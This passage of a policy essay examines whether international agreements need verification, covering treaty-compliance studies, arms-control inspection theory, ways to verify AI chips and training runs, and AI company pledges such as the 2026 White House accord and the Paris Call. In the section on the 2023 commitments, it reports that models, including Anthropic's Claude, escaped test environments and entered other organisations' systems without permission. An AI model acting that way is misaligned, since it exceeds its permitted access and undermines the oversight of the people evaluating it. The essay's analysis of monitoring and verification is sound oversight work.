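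The review's result for oversight is decent evidence that reporting without consequences achieves little, but it is poor evidence about the effect of inspectors with real access. In human rights treaties, oversight usually means a committee that collects and publishes information, with no inspectors who can count warheads or take swabs. The review also left out agreements between two countries, such as SALT I and New START, and so missed some of the strictest inspections in arms control.

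*International law’s effects on health and its social determinants*, the published plan for the review, already listed policy field and enforcement among the comparisons to be made, which makes it less likely that the team went looking for a pattern after seeing the data. But the plan was for a review of health and its social causes, with outcomes such as economic growth, health and trade. Those are sensible measures for a trade treaty, but they wouldn't show whether a country was hiding missiles.

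Treaties seemed to have larger effects when researchers measured those effects at signing than at ratification or once the treaty was in force. Poirier suggests that negotiations may change behaviour because governments talk to each other and the press pays attention. People who want rules first could reasonably cite this finding. But the same pattern would appear if governments signed when they were already changing course, which is the problem Downs and colleagues described.

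The team also found that treaties negotiated by fewer than about five countries did better than those with hundreds of members. This is mildly encouraging for an AI agreement between the United States and China. However, small groups may do well because their members already agree, and the United States and China mostly disagree.

A more recent study, *Peace Rules! The impact of a rule-based international order on peace* (Eslava, Esteves and Rohner, 2025), found more favorable evidence on treaties and war. It used data from 1850 to 2014 and tried to avoid the selection problem by looking at worldwide surges in treaty-making. These surges affect some pairs of countries more than others, for reasons that mostly lie outside any one pair's relations. If treaties matter, the more affected pairs should become more peaceful. The study found this effect between unequal countries, where smaller states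 became less likely to end up at war with stronger ones. The method works only if whatever caused the surges did not also calm those pairs directly. It also measures treaty-making as a whole, so it can't show whether inspections helped.

### Human rights and empty promises

Would-be violators sign human rights treaties almost as readily as other governments do. In *International Human Rights Law and the Politics of Legitimation*, Hafner-Burton, Tsutsui and Meyer found that governments with very bad records ratify these treaties at rates similar to those with good records. They argue that ratifying is an easy way to look respectable.

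In *Human Rights in a Globalizing World*, Hafner-Burton and Tsutsui (2005) examined what governments did after ratifying human rights treaties. They followed 153 countries from 1976 to 1999, using a graded measure of state abuses such as murder, torture and political imprisonment. For each year, they tested whether ratification was associated with more or less repression, controlling for the country's earlier record, income, trade, population and degree of democracy. Their results supported the prediction that ratification would bring no improvement and might even be associated with worse abuse. Guatemala, for example, had ratified all six of the main treaties by 1992, and its abuses reached an extreme in 1994 and 1995.

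Hafner-Burton and Tsutsui suggest that a government can use ratification to deflect pressure. It gains a reputation for supporting human rights, others then find it harder to press for more, and repression grows as the pressure falls. This is very close to the false confidence argument, because foreign governments become less vigilant after receiving a promise. But Hafner-Burton and Tsutsui also offer another explanation, in which repression worsens for other reasons and the treaty is too weak to stop it. They measured repression but not outside pressure, so their data fit both explanations.

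In 2014 the political scientist Christopher Fariss argued that human rights monitors had become stricter over the years, so a government could receive a worse repression score without behaving any worse. After correcting for this, he found that respect for human rights had improved over time, and in later work he found that governments that ratified more treaties tended to behave better. Counts of AI incidents will have the same problem. If companies start reporting more incidents after a new law, the record will look worse even if the technology has become safer.

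Similar doubts apply to the most striking claim in the 2022 review, that the UN Convention on the Rights of the Child was associated with more child labour and worse human rights practices. By 2001 the convention had 191 members, so researchers had hardly any non-members for comparison.

Hafner-Burton and Tsutsui also found that countries whose citizens and groups belonged to more international non-governmental organisations, including campaign groups, tended to become less repressive. This gives some support to people who want rules first. Campaigners cite the treaties as an accepted standard, and governments that have signed find it harder to dismiss criticism as interference. Soviet dissidents used the Helsinki Final Act in this way.

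But this benefit did not depend on whether a government had itself ratified the treaty. Hafner-Burton and Tsutsui expected pressure from campaigners to work on any country, because so many had ratified that the standard applied to everyone. If AI follows the same pattern, a promise that most developers make could help critics of a company that never made it.

Campaigners also need to find out about abuses. When a government makes people disappear, their families know, and in Chile activists worked with Amnesty International to publicise such cases. A secret training run has no victims outside the company to report it. Employees might report it, but only if they are willing to take the risk.

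### Whether the Non-Proliferation Treaty stopped anyone

Among security treaties, researchers have studied the NPT most. *Statistically Identifying the NPT’s Effect on Nuclear Proliferation*, an article from the American think tank CSIS, counts 13 quantitative studies of whether membership is associated with less nuclear proliferation. Their findings conflict, and the article also discusses whether statistics can answer the question.

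Members of the Nuclear Nonproliferation Treaty may be less likely to seek nuclear weapons simply because countries with no interest in a bomb were happy to join. In 2016 Matthew Fuhrmann and Yonatan Lupu tried to account for this by estimating how inclined each country was to join treaties in general. They still found that members were less likely to pursue nuclear weapons. CSIS's *Has the Nuclear Nonproliferation Treaty Limited The Spread of Nuclear Weapons?* sets out two ways Fuhrmann and Lupu think the treaty works. It gives countries better information about each other, which makes cheating riskier, and it affects domestic politics.

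Their correction is better than a plain comparison of members and non-members, but a country's general enthusiasm for treaties may not capture how much it wants nuclear weapons. India joined many treaties but refused this one because it wanted to keep the option of nuclear weapons. Only a handful of countries have ever built nuclear weapons, so reclassifying one or two can change the result. Almost every country is also now a member, which leaves few non-members for comparison.

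CSIS notes that no country has produced nuclear weapons while subject to the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty and its safeguards. But North Korea made its plutonium while it was a member and tested its first bomb after leaving.

Even if Fuhrmann and Lupu are right, their result doesn't show whether rules should come before the tools to verify them. Members accepted a promise and inspections together, so the effect could come from the promise, the inspections or the trade in civilian nuclear technology that membership made easier. If the estimate is correct for the years before 1991, the treaty helped while its inspectors were still easy to evade, which would be some support for starting with rudimentary verification.

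### A score for the checks themselves

Wan and colleagues scored 31 arms control agreements on verification. The work came out of a two-day event in April 2026, at which about 60 specialists and students used a database kept by the Alva Myrdal Centre, a disarmament institute at Uppsala University in Sweden. START I scored 58.69 out of 100 and New START 56.84. The 2015 nuclear agreement with Iran scored 48.82, the Biological Weapons Convention 18.82 and the Antarctic Treaty 17.35.

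The score combines six features:

- how many checking mechanisms the agreement has (weight 2.0)
- how much access inspectors get (2.0)
- whether inspections start automatically or a party can delay or refuse them (1.5)
- how many stages of a weapon's life the checks cover (1.5)
- whether the inspectors are independent of the parties
- whether the agreement provides for national technical means

The last two have lower weights because Wan and colleagues consider them part of the institutional background. With a weight of 1.0 each, the number of mechanisms and the depth of access together make up 44 per cent of the score, compared with a third if all six counted equally. Neither weighting is obviously correct. Readers can adjust the weights in an online tool and see how the rankings change.

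Agreements on more dangerous weapons scored about 14 points higher on average. But there were large exceptions, and Wan and colleagues think politics explains them better than how dangerous the weapons were. Agreements between two equal rivals tended to have stronger checks, because each side had the means and the motive to insist on them.

The scores measure a treaty's written provisions, so the Biological Weapons Convention gets nearly 19 points even though it has no inspectors. New START's text did not change when inspections stopped in 2020, so its score would be the same for a year with 18 inspections and a year with none.

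High scores aren't associated with longer-lasting agreements, either. The four highest-scoring agreements are START I, New START, the INF Treaty and the Iran agreement, and only START I ran its full term without a major crisis. The Antarctic Treaty scored less than a third as high as START I, but it has kept military bases off the continent since 1961.

Governments demand the most inspections from the rivals they trust least, and those agreements are the most likely to collapse anyway. So if treaties with more inspections end sooner, that doesn't show that the inspections shorten them. Similarly, patients given the strongest drug may die more often because doctors give it to the sickest.

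Wan and colleagues expect governments to apply lighter checks to AI, mainly reporting requirements and reviews triggered when a model crosses a threshold. They consider deep access to systems and training data much harder to arrange. The forecast may be realistic, but it fits poorly with their view that access and automatic inspections matter most when the parties are likely to cheat. The scores also don't show that lighter checks would be enough, since the exercise did not look at whether any agreement succeeded.

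### What nobody has measured

None of these researchers measured false confidence. Data on ratifications and outcomes can't show whether a government trusted a treaty. Intelligence assessments and budget papers might reveal this for a few old treaties.

These studies also did not measure the effect of putting rules or tools first. A study of that would need the date of each rule, the date each method of checking it became usable, and some measure of later cheating. It would also need enough agreements to distinguish an effect from chance. Suppose researchers had 30 agreements, half with good tools from the start and half without, and found serious cheating in three of the first group and six of the second. Even if the true rate were 30 per cent in both groups, chance alone would produce a gap of three or more nearly a third of the time.

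The real numbers are less favourable than that, because most arms control agreements had at least some checks from the start, so the group without them would be much smaller than 15. Governments also tend to leave checks out when the weapon is hard to monitor or the other side refuses inspectors, and cheating would be more likely in those cases anyway.

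## Why some technologies are easier to check, and where AI falls

*Why Arms Control Is So Rare* (Coe and Vaynman, 2019) argues that governments are reluctant to accept inspectors in large part because inspectors who learn enough to confirm that a country is keeping a rule also learn things that would help their own government defeat that country.

Countries spent about $2.7 trillion on their armed forces in 2016. Rivals could often keep the same balance of power for less by agreeing on limits, but they seldom do. Political scientists Coe and Vaynman find the usual explanation, fear of secret cheating, incomplete because a government could remove that fear by letting its rival inspect anything.

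### Seeing enough without revealing too much

In one model, a state might secretly arm while another watches it. The watcher can respond by arming too or by going to war. The watched state chooses whether to let inspectors in. If it refuses, the watcher has to rely on satellites, spies and intercepted messages.

For a deal to hold, the watcher needs a good enough chance of catching a cheat. Let λ be the chance that a secret effort succeeds in a given period, τ the chance that the watcher detects it if it has not yet succeeded, and *k* what the effort costs. *G* is what a finished weapon would gain the cheat compared with getting caught, and *S* is the most the watcher could offer for keeping the deal. Leaving out the discount on future gains, the cheat is better off complying if

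(λ + τ(1 − λ)) × *S* ≥ λ × *G* − *k*

The left side is the expected loss of the deal's rewards, which end if the watcher detects the effort or the weapon appears. The right side is the expected gain from trying. Suppose *S* is 10, *G* is 40 and *k* is 1. If the effort has a 10 per cent chance of success in each period, a 22 per cent chance of detection is enough to deter it. If the chance of success doubles to 20 per cent, the chance of detection must rise to about 63 per cent. Fast-moving technologies therefore need much closer monitoring.

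There is also a limit to how much access a state will allow. Inspectors at a military base may notice where its defences are weak or what other weapons it holds. Beyond some point, their government would gain more by using this knowledge than by keeping the deal, so the inspected state refuses that much access. A deal is possible only if cheating can be caught with less access than this. The model implies that if inspections revealed only whether a state was complying, some deal would always be possible, however tempting it was to cheat.

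Iraq is their starkest example. The Special Security Office was responsible for both concealing Iraq's weapons programmes and guarding Saddam Hussein. The CIA had penetrated earlier inspection teams and reportedly used their visits to coordinate with people plotting a coup. Iraq therefore had good reason to keep inspectors away from the office even after giving up its weapons, but American officials took the obstruction as a sign that it still had them. Coe and Vaynman conclude that the 2003 war would have been avoided without this conflict between inspections and Saddam's security. That conclusion goes further than the evidence, since inspectors returned in 2002 and found no revived nuclear programme, but the invasion still went ahead.

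Between the world wars, Britain resisted inspections of its armed forces partly because they would have revealed how little it had in store, which a British minister called "the bareness of the cupboard". The great powers did agree to limit battleships, which take years to build in yards that spies can watch. Nobody hid a whole battleship, although Downs and colleagues' examples of overweight ships suggest that watching from outside missed a good deal.

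The amount of inspection that states will accept can change. In the early 1980s the United States proposed inspecting Soviet missile facilities at any time and place, then realised that it could not accept the same inspections itself. In the second round of talks, American negotiators asked for access to only one production plant, with a sensor that would show whether a missile was of the banned type and little else. Soviet leaders decided that their generals were resisting inspections mainly to hide waste and incompetence. The 1987 missile treaty followed because the inspections would reveal less and Soviet leaders had changed their minds about what they had to lose.

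### Missile silos, fermenters and data centres

Vaynman and Volpe (2023) explain in *Dual Use Deception* why the conflict is worse for some technologies than for others. One factor is how easily an outsider can distinguish military from civilian use, which determines how closely inspectors have to look. This depends on what the equipment looks like, how a country develops and deploys it, and how fast civilian equipment can be converted to military use. A second factor, which they call integration, is how widely the armed forces and the economy use the technology. The more widely it is used, the more unrelated secrets an inspector is likely to see.

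| | Few uses | Many uses |
|---|---|---|
| **Military use easy to distinguish** | Long-range missiles since about 1970: the best prospects for agreement | Warships and aircraft: states watch from outside or restrict inspections |
| **Military use hard to distinguish** | Nuclear material: close inspection of a narrow set of sites | Modern biotechnology, drones and cyber weapons: the "dead zone" |

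A missile silo is a large, fixed object with no civilian purpose, but missiles were once harder to tell apart from space rockets. In 1964, when the superpowers discussed freezing their missile forces, Soviet military and space rockets used the same boosters and launch sites, so the Americans asked for inspections, which the Soviets refused. By the early 1970s the missiles were in silos and the space rockets had grown bigger. Better satellites and these differences between the rockets probably both helped bring about the agreement that followed. Coe and Vaynman credit the satellites, while Vaynman and Volpe cite a 1971 American intelligence estimate that stressed the differences.

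The same fermenter can make beer, vaccines or biological agents, and it is often in a factory full of commercial secrets. Spacecraft became harder to check, for similar reasons, during the 1970s. A craft that can dock with a satellite to repair it can also sabotage it, and Soviet negotiators repeatedly asked to include the American space shuttle in talks on banning anti-satellite weapons, which ultimately failed.

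Daley places AI data centres somewhere between silos and fermenters. The buildings are fairly easy to recognise because they hold thousands of specialised chips and need a great deal of power and cooling. But the chips look the same whether they are training a chatbot or a military planning system. A rule about how many chips a country has is therefore a bit like a limit on warships, while a rule about what the chips are used for is closer to a ban on making anthrax in fermenters.

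Vaynman and Volpe expect AI to fall into the dead zone and its control to face "insurmountable challenges". Their evidence gives this some support. They studied 24 technologies in 29 cases, counting a technology again when its properties changed. Of the five cases in the dead zone, only biotechnology produced an agreement, the Biological Weapons Convention, which has no inspectors. But they graded the technologies themselves, and only two cases are in the group with the best prospects. They also left out technologies that only improve other weapons, and components such as microprocessors, so their forecast for AI goes beyond the cases they tested. The forecast is about military software and applies less to limits on chips.

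Governments can sometimes avoid distinguishing military from civilian use by limiting both. Coe and Vaynman observe that the interwar powers could in principle have banned all motor vehicles, which would have been easier to verify than a ban on military ones. The economic cost made this absurd. A cap on all AI chips would also be easier to verify than a cap on only those put to military use. It would do some economic harm too, though less than a ban on motor vehicles, because the chips that might train a dangerous model also run commercial products.

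### What outsiders can find out about AI

The Machine Intelligence Research Institute's *Summary* (2026) of Scher and Thiergart's report on verification separates three things governments would want to know: where the AI chips are, how their owners use them, and what the resulting models can do. Each is harder to establish than the one before.

Governments can already check a good deal about chips and buildings. Inspectors can count the chips at a known site and return to see whether any have left. Satellite images, suppliers' records and construction contracts can help find sites that nobody reported. *Verification methods for international AI agreements* sorts ten methods into those that need no cooperation, those that need permission to enter, and those that need special rules about hardware. Methods that need no cooperation can start immediately, but they are better at finding a building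 than at showing what happens inside it. The biggest gap is chips sold before anyone kept track of them. Inspectors could follow new chips from the factory, but would have to work out where the older ones went.

The size of a training run is harder to measure. An outsider can compare the developer's reported figure with the number of chips and the electricity they used. That may expose a crude lie, but it leaves a margin of error. In a country with a million chips, a 5 per cent margin leaves 50,000 chips unaccounted for, enough to complete a run of 10²⁶ calculations in about 58 days.

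The purpose of a run is even harder to check. Patterns of power use can help distinguish training a model from running a finished one, but they don't show whether the model is for medicine or weapons. The distinction between training and use is also becoming less informative, because developers use finished models to generate training data for new ones. Someone would have to examine the code and data to establish a run's purpose, and even that might not be enough if the same model later served several customers.

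Outsiders can test the abilities of a public model without entering the developer's premises. They can't do this for a model that a company or army keeps to itself, and the developer of a public model might recognise the testers and give them a less capable version. The UK AI Security Institute has worked with Anthropic and OpenMined, a non-profit, on a pilot in which security features in the chips kept both the model and the test questions confidential. But a model that fails a test might have passed with better instructions or tools. Fujimoto and Benz contrast this with nuclear verification, where trained experts can check physical measurements against objective standards. Methods for examining a model's internal workings can't yet produce evidence that AI experts would generally accept.

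### Six layers of checks

The most detailed account of how these checks might fit together is by Baker, Kulp and colleagues (2025), in *Verifying International Agreements on AI*, a RAND working paper based partly on 18 expert interviews. It covers rules on work that uses thousands of advanced chips for several months. Someone checking such a rule would need to know whether:

- each reported use of the chips really happened as described
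- the reported work kept the rule
- the known data centres did any large unreported work
- there were any hidden clusters of chips

A cheater needs to get past only one of these checks. If a system would catch 90 per cent of false reports but only 30 per cent of hidden clusters, a sensible cheater will hide a cluster and be caught only 30 per cent of the time. Even a very good test of reported training runs can therefore add almost nothing to security if nobody is looking for hidden clusters.

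Baker and colleagues describe six layers, each of which could in principle be used to answer all four questions. They rank the layers by readiness but don't estimate when each will be ready. The best guide to timing is Harack and colleagues' estimate that special hardware in data centres would take a few years of serious effort. The preparation times below are rough and combine that ranking with this estimate.

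| Layer | How it works | Maturity | Preparation |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Chip security features** | The chips keep signed records of what they did | Early versions are on sale, but a capable state could probably defeat them | Probably the longest, since insecure chips may need replacing |
| **Network taps** | Separate devices sample the data passing between chips | Designs and methods of analysis are incomplete | A few years or more, because the strongest versions need redesigned equipment |
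| **Physical sensors** | Meters record power use, and trusted computers repeat parts of the reported work | Simple sensors exist, but the analysis has unsolved problems | A few years of serious effort |
| **Whistleblower programmes** | Employees can safely report a breach | Ready to use, with uncertain results | Little, once governments agree on the rules |
| **Staff interviews** | Inspectors question employees and look for inconsistencies | Ready to use, with uncertain results | Little, once governments agree on access |
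| **National intelligence** | States use their own spies and intercepts | Already in use, with uncertain results | Little for states that have good agencies |

The chip features would reveal the most because they record the computation directly, but they are also the hardest to trust. The makers of fast chips often put speed ahead of security, and a government may suspect that a rival's factory has tampered with the chips. Many hardware flaws cannot be repaired after manufacture. Replacing four million chips at $30,000 each would cost $120 billion, and there are more than four million in the world. Separate devices avoid part of this problem, because both sides can examine a simple sensor and fit it to existing chips. But these devices measure the computation only from outside, so their results are less precise, and a thorough system might need millions of devices.

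Small pilots have begun since the paper appeared, but nothing suggests that the technical layers are ready for use against a determined state. The Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative would be surprised if industry on its own reached the level of security that governments demand in arms control.

The human layers are ready sooner because large projects involve many people. OpenAI listed 287 contributors to GPT-4, and Google listed 1,254 for its first Gemini models. If each of 287 people who knew about a breach had an independent 1 per cent chance of reporting it in a given year, the chance of at least one report would be 94 per cent. If only 20 people knew, it would be 18 per cent. Both figures are too high because a government can pick loyal staff and watch them. Using AI to do research also weakens these layers, because the developer needs fewer people who might report a breach.

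Several imperfect layers of verification can still be useful together. If three layers each had a 30 per cent chance of catching a breach, and their failures were unrelated, at least one would catch it 66 per cent of the time. The layers also protect each other, since tampering with a sensor requires people, and one of them may reveal it.

### A threshold that shrinks

Scher and Thiergart use training compute as a stand-in for danger because researchers don't understand AI safety well enough to verify it directly. Better algorithms weaken the link between compute and danger because they let developers build equally capable models with less compute.

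Ho and colleagues estimated in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (December 2025) that algorithms were becoming about six times as efficient each year. At that rate, a model that takes 10²⁶ calculations to train today would take about 4.6 × 10²³ in three years. A developer who now needs 50,000 chips for 58 days to train it would need about 8,300 chips for the same period next year, 1,400 the year after and 230 the year after that. Baker and colleagues designed their checks for training runs that use thousands of chips, so within three years the checks could not reliably detect the training of the same model. Faster chips would make this happen sooner.

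Regulators can lower the threshold, but the rule then covers more companies and eventually ordinary equipment. A hundred high-end gaming cards have about as much computing power as 33 data-centre chips of the same generation, so a threshold of a few dozen chips would require tracking gamers' computers. Daley adds that some new abilities need no new training run, because a model can reason better by doing more computation when it answers.

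Baker and colleagues accept that no fixed compute threshold can hold back a given ability forever. They see verification as a way to monitor the newest models while governments prepare defences against those models' abilities. If preparing defences took too long, governments could slow AI progress by restricting chip production and perhaps the most expensive experiments on algorithms, though the drawbacks would be serious. A threshold may therefore still be worth having if the agreement says who will revise it and how often.

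### When better monitoring makes agreement harder

Coe and Vaynman expect better sensors to help arms control, because states can then watch each other without sending inspectors. Daley agrees that this happens but calls it "only half of the ledger". The software that spots a forbidden training run in a set of records can also extract other information from them. Records that show only whether a laboratory is complying might reveal more when combined with power use, job advertisements and satellite images, such as when its next model is due or how quickly the country could mobilise its chips in a crisis. The other side can also keep the records and analyse them again with better AI in ten years.

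A government that expects this will offer less data. Its rival will then have more doubts and demand closer checks, which makes the fear of spying worse. In Coe and Vaynman's terms, better analysis reduces both the access needed to catch a cheat and the access that is safe to give. If the safe amount falls faster than the needed amount, a deal that was possible with the old technology becomes impossible with the new.

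None of Daley's historical examples is a negotiation that failed because monitoring had improved. The missile sensor of 1987 instead made agreement easier, because it revealed little beyond the answer to one question. As a remedy, Daley similarly proposes that the inspected side be able to confirm what a monitoring system collected, kept and passed on, a property he calls "filterability". Researchers have shown how to measure and reduce leaks in six narrow verification tasks, but not across a whole system facing a hostile state.

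Cryptographic proofs could in theory prevent most leaks. But Baker and colleagues estimated in 2025 that one such method needed about 500,000 times as much computation as running the model, and such methods did not hide the model's design, which companies guard closely. For now, governments would have to accept some leakage or some doubt.

Politics, as well as technology, affects whether rivals reach an agreement. Vaynman argues in a 2026 book that political uncertainty, for instance after a change of leader, can lead adversaries to risk an agreement they would earlier have refused. A new government may accept a verification system that its predecessor considered too revealing.

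### Trusting the device

A technical check can create false confidence more easily than a promise can. Few officials would treat a rival's promise as proof, but a signed record from a tamper-resistant chip looks like proof, even though a compromised chip's record looks the same.

Suppose a government thinks there is a 20 per cent chance that its rival is breaking a rule. A device catches 99 per cent of breaches when it works, but there is a 25 per cent chance that a cheating rival has found a way round it. A clean report should then lower the government's estimate to about 6 per cent. An official who forgets that the rival might have defeated the device would put it at about 0.2 per cent.

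Further clean reports from the same device hardly help. After ten of them, the estimate should still be about 6 per cent, because a cheat who can fool the device once can probably fool it ten times. Yet ten clean reports in a row will seem very reassuring. A different kind of check, such as interviewing the staff, would be more informative than another year of the same records.

Baker and colleagues report that hardware security has a mixed record at best, and that individual researchers on small budgets have repeatedly defeated leading companies' protections. Intel counted 55 vulnerabilities found in 2024 in its own and a competitor's hardware security technologies. Manufacturers can fix many such flaws, and their discovery is a sign that people are looking for them. But a state that finds a flaw has a strong reason to keep it secret.

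Protecting secrets can make misplaced trust worse. The system that best protects the inspected side's secrets reports only "pass" or "fail", so legislators and the public cannot tell how close the result was or how much the check could have missed. Publishing the margins of error, as Daley proposes, would reveal very little and make it harder for a minister to present a weak check as a strong one.

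Even a perfect device can mislead if the rule it checks is wrong. Baker and colleagues point out that confirming that a run stayed below a threshold, or that a model scored below a limit on a test, doesn't show that the model is safe. Accurate launcher counts under SALT I had the same weakness.

### Which rules could have checks now

A cap on the number of chips is probably the easiest limit on AI to check, because inspectors need to know only whether the count is complete, not what the chips are doing. Governments could start basic checks on a cap, or on a requirement to register large data centres, as soon as they agreed to admit inspectors. The inspectors would miss some older chips and perhaps a well-hidden site.

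Regulators could use weaker checks for a rule that developers must report very large training runs. They could compare the reports with chip counts and power use, interview staff and protect whistleblowers. These checks would probably catch a careless company, but they would give little assurance about a government that had planned its deception.

Rules that require developers to do something are generally easier to check than bans, because developers can produce evidence that they complied. If a rule requires a particular safety test before a model goes on sale, outsiders can ask for the results and repeat the test on the public version. But they would not learn about models the company uses only internally.

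Other promises could hardly be checked today except through leaks or spying. These include a ban on a type of research that needs few chips, a limit on what an army does with a model it already has, and a promise that no secret model has a certain dangerous ability. Small projects leave little physical evidence, and a finished model can be copied to places no inspector knows about.

For technologies in the dead zone, Vaynman and Volpe suggest restricting what states do rather than what they possess. For example, governments might agree not to use AI to attack hospitals' computer systems. Others could then look for the effects of an attack without inspecting anyone's models. But they would find a breach only after it had done harm, and they would still have to work out who was responsible.

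## What AI pledges without verification have done so far

AI companies have mostly promised to do things, such as testing their models or publishing a safety policy, which should be easier to check than promises not to do something. So far, outsiders have usually been able to tell whether a company published a document, but seldom whether it did the work the document describes.

### Washington in 2023, Seoul in 2024

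On 21 July 2023, Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Inflection, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI made voluntary commitments at the White House. They promised to test the security of their systems, partly with independent experts, to share information about risks, and to invest in cybersecurity and safeguards against insider threats, according to Akin Gump's *White House Partners with Industry on AI Commitments* (2023). Nine more companies joined over the following year, but nobody was responsible for checking whether the companies kept their commitments.

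*Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?* (2025), by Jennifer Wang and three colleagues, scored the 16 companies on the eight commitments, based on what they had disclosed in public. OpenAI scored highest, at 83 per cent, and the average was 53 per cent. The seven original signatories averaged about 69 per cent, and the eight that joined in September 2023 averaged about 45 per cent. The companies scored worst on protecting model weights, where the average was 17 per cent and 11 of them scored zero.

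The researchers could credit only what companies had published, and companies have good reasons not to describe their security in detail, so a zero doesn't mean that a company left its weights unprotected. But the public had no evidence either way for 11 of the 16 signatories.

The promise to test models had a different problem, which was that a company could keep it even if its models escaped during the tests. Anthropic, Meta and OpenAI, all original signatories, disclosed in 2026 that models had reached beyond their test environments. Anthropic reported four cases in which its Claude models got onto the internet during an evaluation and entered other organisations' systems without permission (Mascellino (2026), in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*). An auditor who asked only whether these companies tested their models would still have had to answer yes.

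At a summit in Seoul in May 2024, 16 companies, later 20, each promised to publish a policy by February 2025 defining the level of risk it considered intolerable. Each also promised not to develop or deploy a model at all if it could not keep the risks below that level. By the end of 2025, METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, had counted twelve companies with such policies. Publishing a policy was the easiest part of the pledge, and eight of the 20 had apparently not done it.

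In August 2025, 60 British parliamentarians accused Google of breaking the Seoul commitments by releasing its Gemini 2.5 Pro model in March and publishing safety information about it only weeks later. Google replied that it was keeping its promises. The two sides disagreed about how soon Google had promised to publish. Nobody disputed the dates, so better monitoring would not have settled the argument.

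Companies also set their own limits and could rewrite them. In April 2025 OpenAI gave itself the option of relaxing its requirements if a rival released a dangerous model without comparable safeguards. Time reported that in February 2026 Anthropic dropped its promise not to train a more capable model unless it could guarantee adequate safeguards in advance. The company argued that stopping alone would help nobody while its competitors carried on. Both changes were public, so they need not have misled anyone. But they fit what Downs and colleagues found in treaties, because most of the leading developers kept the easier promise to publish a policy while two of them loosened their harder commitments on safeguards.

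### A call for human control

On 21 September 2026, leaders from more than twenty countries issued the Call for Control of Frontier AI Models, which called for stronger human supervision of the most advanced AI systems, according to Le Monde Informatique's *Appel à renforcer le contrôle de l'IA*. France did not sign it, but seven weeks later President Emmanuel Macron hosted the meeting that produced the Paris Call, whose signatories cited the Call for Control as part of the groundwork.

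The pledge was closer to a request. Very few countries have an AI developer near the frontier, so most governments that ask for tighter control have no such company to supervise. They give up little by signing, and any breach would be hard to detect.

A request can still be useful if others quote it, as Soviet dissidents quoted the Helsinki Final Act. The Paris signatories quoted this one almost at once. But to check compliance, somebody would have to define "human supervision" as an action that an outsider can observe. For example, a company might have to name the person who approves each large training run and can stop it.

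### "Morally binding"

On 29 September, eight days after the Call for Control, President Trump and the heads of six companies signed a two-page accord called the Joint Commitment on Frontier Responsibilities. Sundar Pichai signed for Google, Dario Amodei for Anthropic, Mark Zuckerberg for Meta, Greg Brockman for OpenAI, Elon Musk for xAI and Jensen Huang for the chipmaker Nvidia.

The accord has four layers, described in Webindia123's *Trump-Tech czars sign "morally binding" accord on super intelligence* (2026):

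- The company monitors its models' abilities and alignment during training and use. It watches for cyber, biological and chemical dangers, and makes sure that models do not break into computer systems.
- An internal team checks that this monitoring works and that somebody fixes any problems.
- An independent auditor or evaluator from outside the company makes the same assessment.
- An independent committee of the company's board receives reports from all of them.

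This is more checking than the 2023 signatories offered, and it resembles the way large companies have their accounts audited. For company accounts, though, the law sets the standards, and listed companies must publish the auditor's opinion. Yet Enron's auditor still approved misleading accounts, and in 2002 Congress created a public body to inspect the auditors themselves. Under the AI accord, the companies choose their evaluators and will work out the standards together at regular meetings. The reports go to the company's own board. Görgen (2026) objects in *The AI “owners” are in and out of control* that no public authority receives the reports or can impose sanctions.

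Tom Wheeler, a former chairman of the US Federal Communications Commission, also criticizes the accord for leaving companies free to decide the scope and scale of their own oversight, in *Trump's 'morally binding' AI pact is not enough* (2026). A company could therefore hire a competent, honest auditor and ask it to examine only the controls that work, and the resulting report would be accurate but misleading.

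The accord had no enforcement mechanism (Duball, in *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments*). Trump called it "morally binding" and praised the companies' "tremendous self-policing". He told reporters that the models were so complex that it was very hard for an outsider to "get into these models". That is a fair description of the verification problem, but a weak reason to leave it unaddressed. He expected the Justice Department, the FBI and the CIA to catch anyone who misused a model.

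Trump left out the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), as Duball points out. The FTC can act against companies that deceive consumers, so although the accord has no penalties of its own, a firm that advertised audits it never had might face a case if the agency were willing to bring one. Lina Khan, a former FTC chair, dismissed the accord and called self-regulation by big technology companies "a proven failure" (ABC News' *Former FTC Chair Khan dismisses 'constitution' signed by AI leaders to self-police* (2026)).

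The accord also has defenders. In *The Joint Commitment on Frontier AI Is an Innovative Solution*, published by the libertarian Cato Institute, Londono (2026) calls it "in many ways a positive step" towards a self-regulation standard, but accepts that it leaves other questions open. Zuckerberg told reporters it was "a start". The signatories wrote that it might make sense to turn the four layers into law over time.

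The best argument for the accord is that the realistic alternative in Washington was probably no agreement at all, since Trump opposed a federal law and Congress was at an impasse. If the companies do hire outside evaluators, they will also pay for people and methods that a later law could use. This is the rules-first argument on a small scale. It's reasonable, but it would be stronger if the companies had to publish what the evaluators found.

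Wheeler's position is closer to this than his headline suggests. At the G7 meeting in June 2026, AI executives proposed a common framework in which they would share the work of setting standards with governments. His Brookings article on the proposal, *G7 should accept AI standards offer, but make it enforceable* (2026), advised governments to accept it if they and civil society joined the process and the results were enforceable. He and the accord's defenders disagree mainly about who should write the standards and what should happen to a company that fails to meet them.

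The American government may have a better check outside the accord. In June 2026 Trump ordered a group led by the National Security Agency to develop a framework for examining models for up to thirty days before their release. But the framework is secret, as De Mooy (2026) complains in *Five Questions the US Government Should Answer*. The public therefore can't judge how much reassurance to take from these tests, though officials might learn a great deal from them.

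Outsiders could find out fairly soon whether the accord means much by asking each company who its external evaluator is, which models the evaluator may see (including unreleased ones), and whether it can publish its findings without the company's permission. A company could refuse to answer and still comply with the accord's wording.

### The Paris Call and its qualifiers

The Paris Call of 9 November 2026 covers more subjects than the White House accord and includes governments as well as companies. Its signatories committed to a common framework for evaluating frontier models, clearer responsibility for harm, and early warning of serious incidents. Its language on outside testing is the most heavily qualified.

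In the *Paris Declaration on AI safety and security* (2026, Dutch government's copy on Government.nl), developers promised to support evaluations by qualified independent evaluators "where appropriate and proportionate to the risk" and "as appropriate and consistent with existing practices and arrangements". It is hard to think of conduct that would clearly break this promise. A company that allows no outside testing could argue that this is its existing practice, and one that allows some could argue that a particular model did not need it.

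Elsewhere the language is much firmer. The signatories commit to "strict compliance with rigorous safety standards", with oversight by national authorities and independent evaluation by third parties. But the standards are those that national authorities have set or recognised, and many have not yet set or recognised any for frontier models. An advantage of this wording is that the commitment could become demanding later without being rewritten.

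Some of the other promises would be easier to check:

| Promise | Limits in the wording | What outsiders could check |
|---|---|---|
| **Shutdown mechanisms**, including during training and internal use | Covers only operations within the developer's control | A developer could demonstrate a shutdown in front of witnesses |
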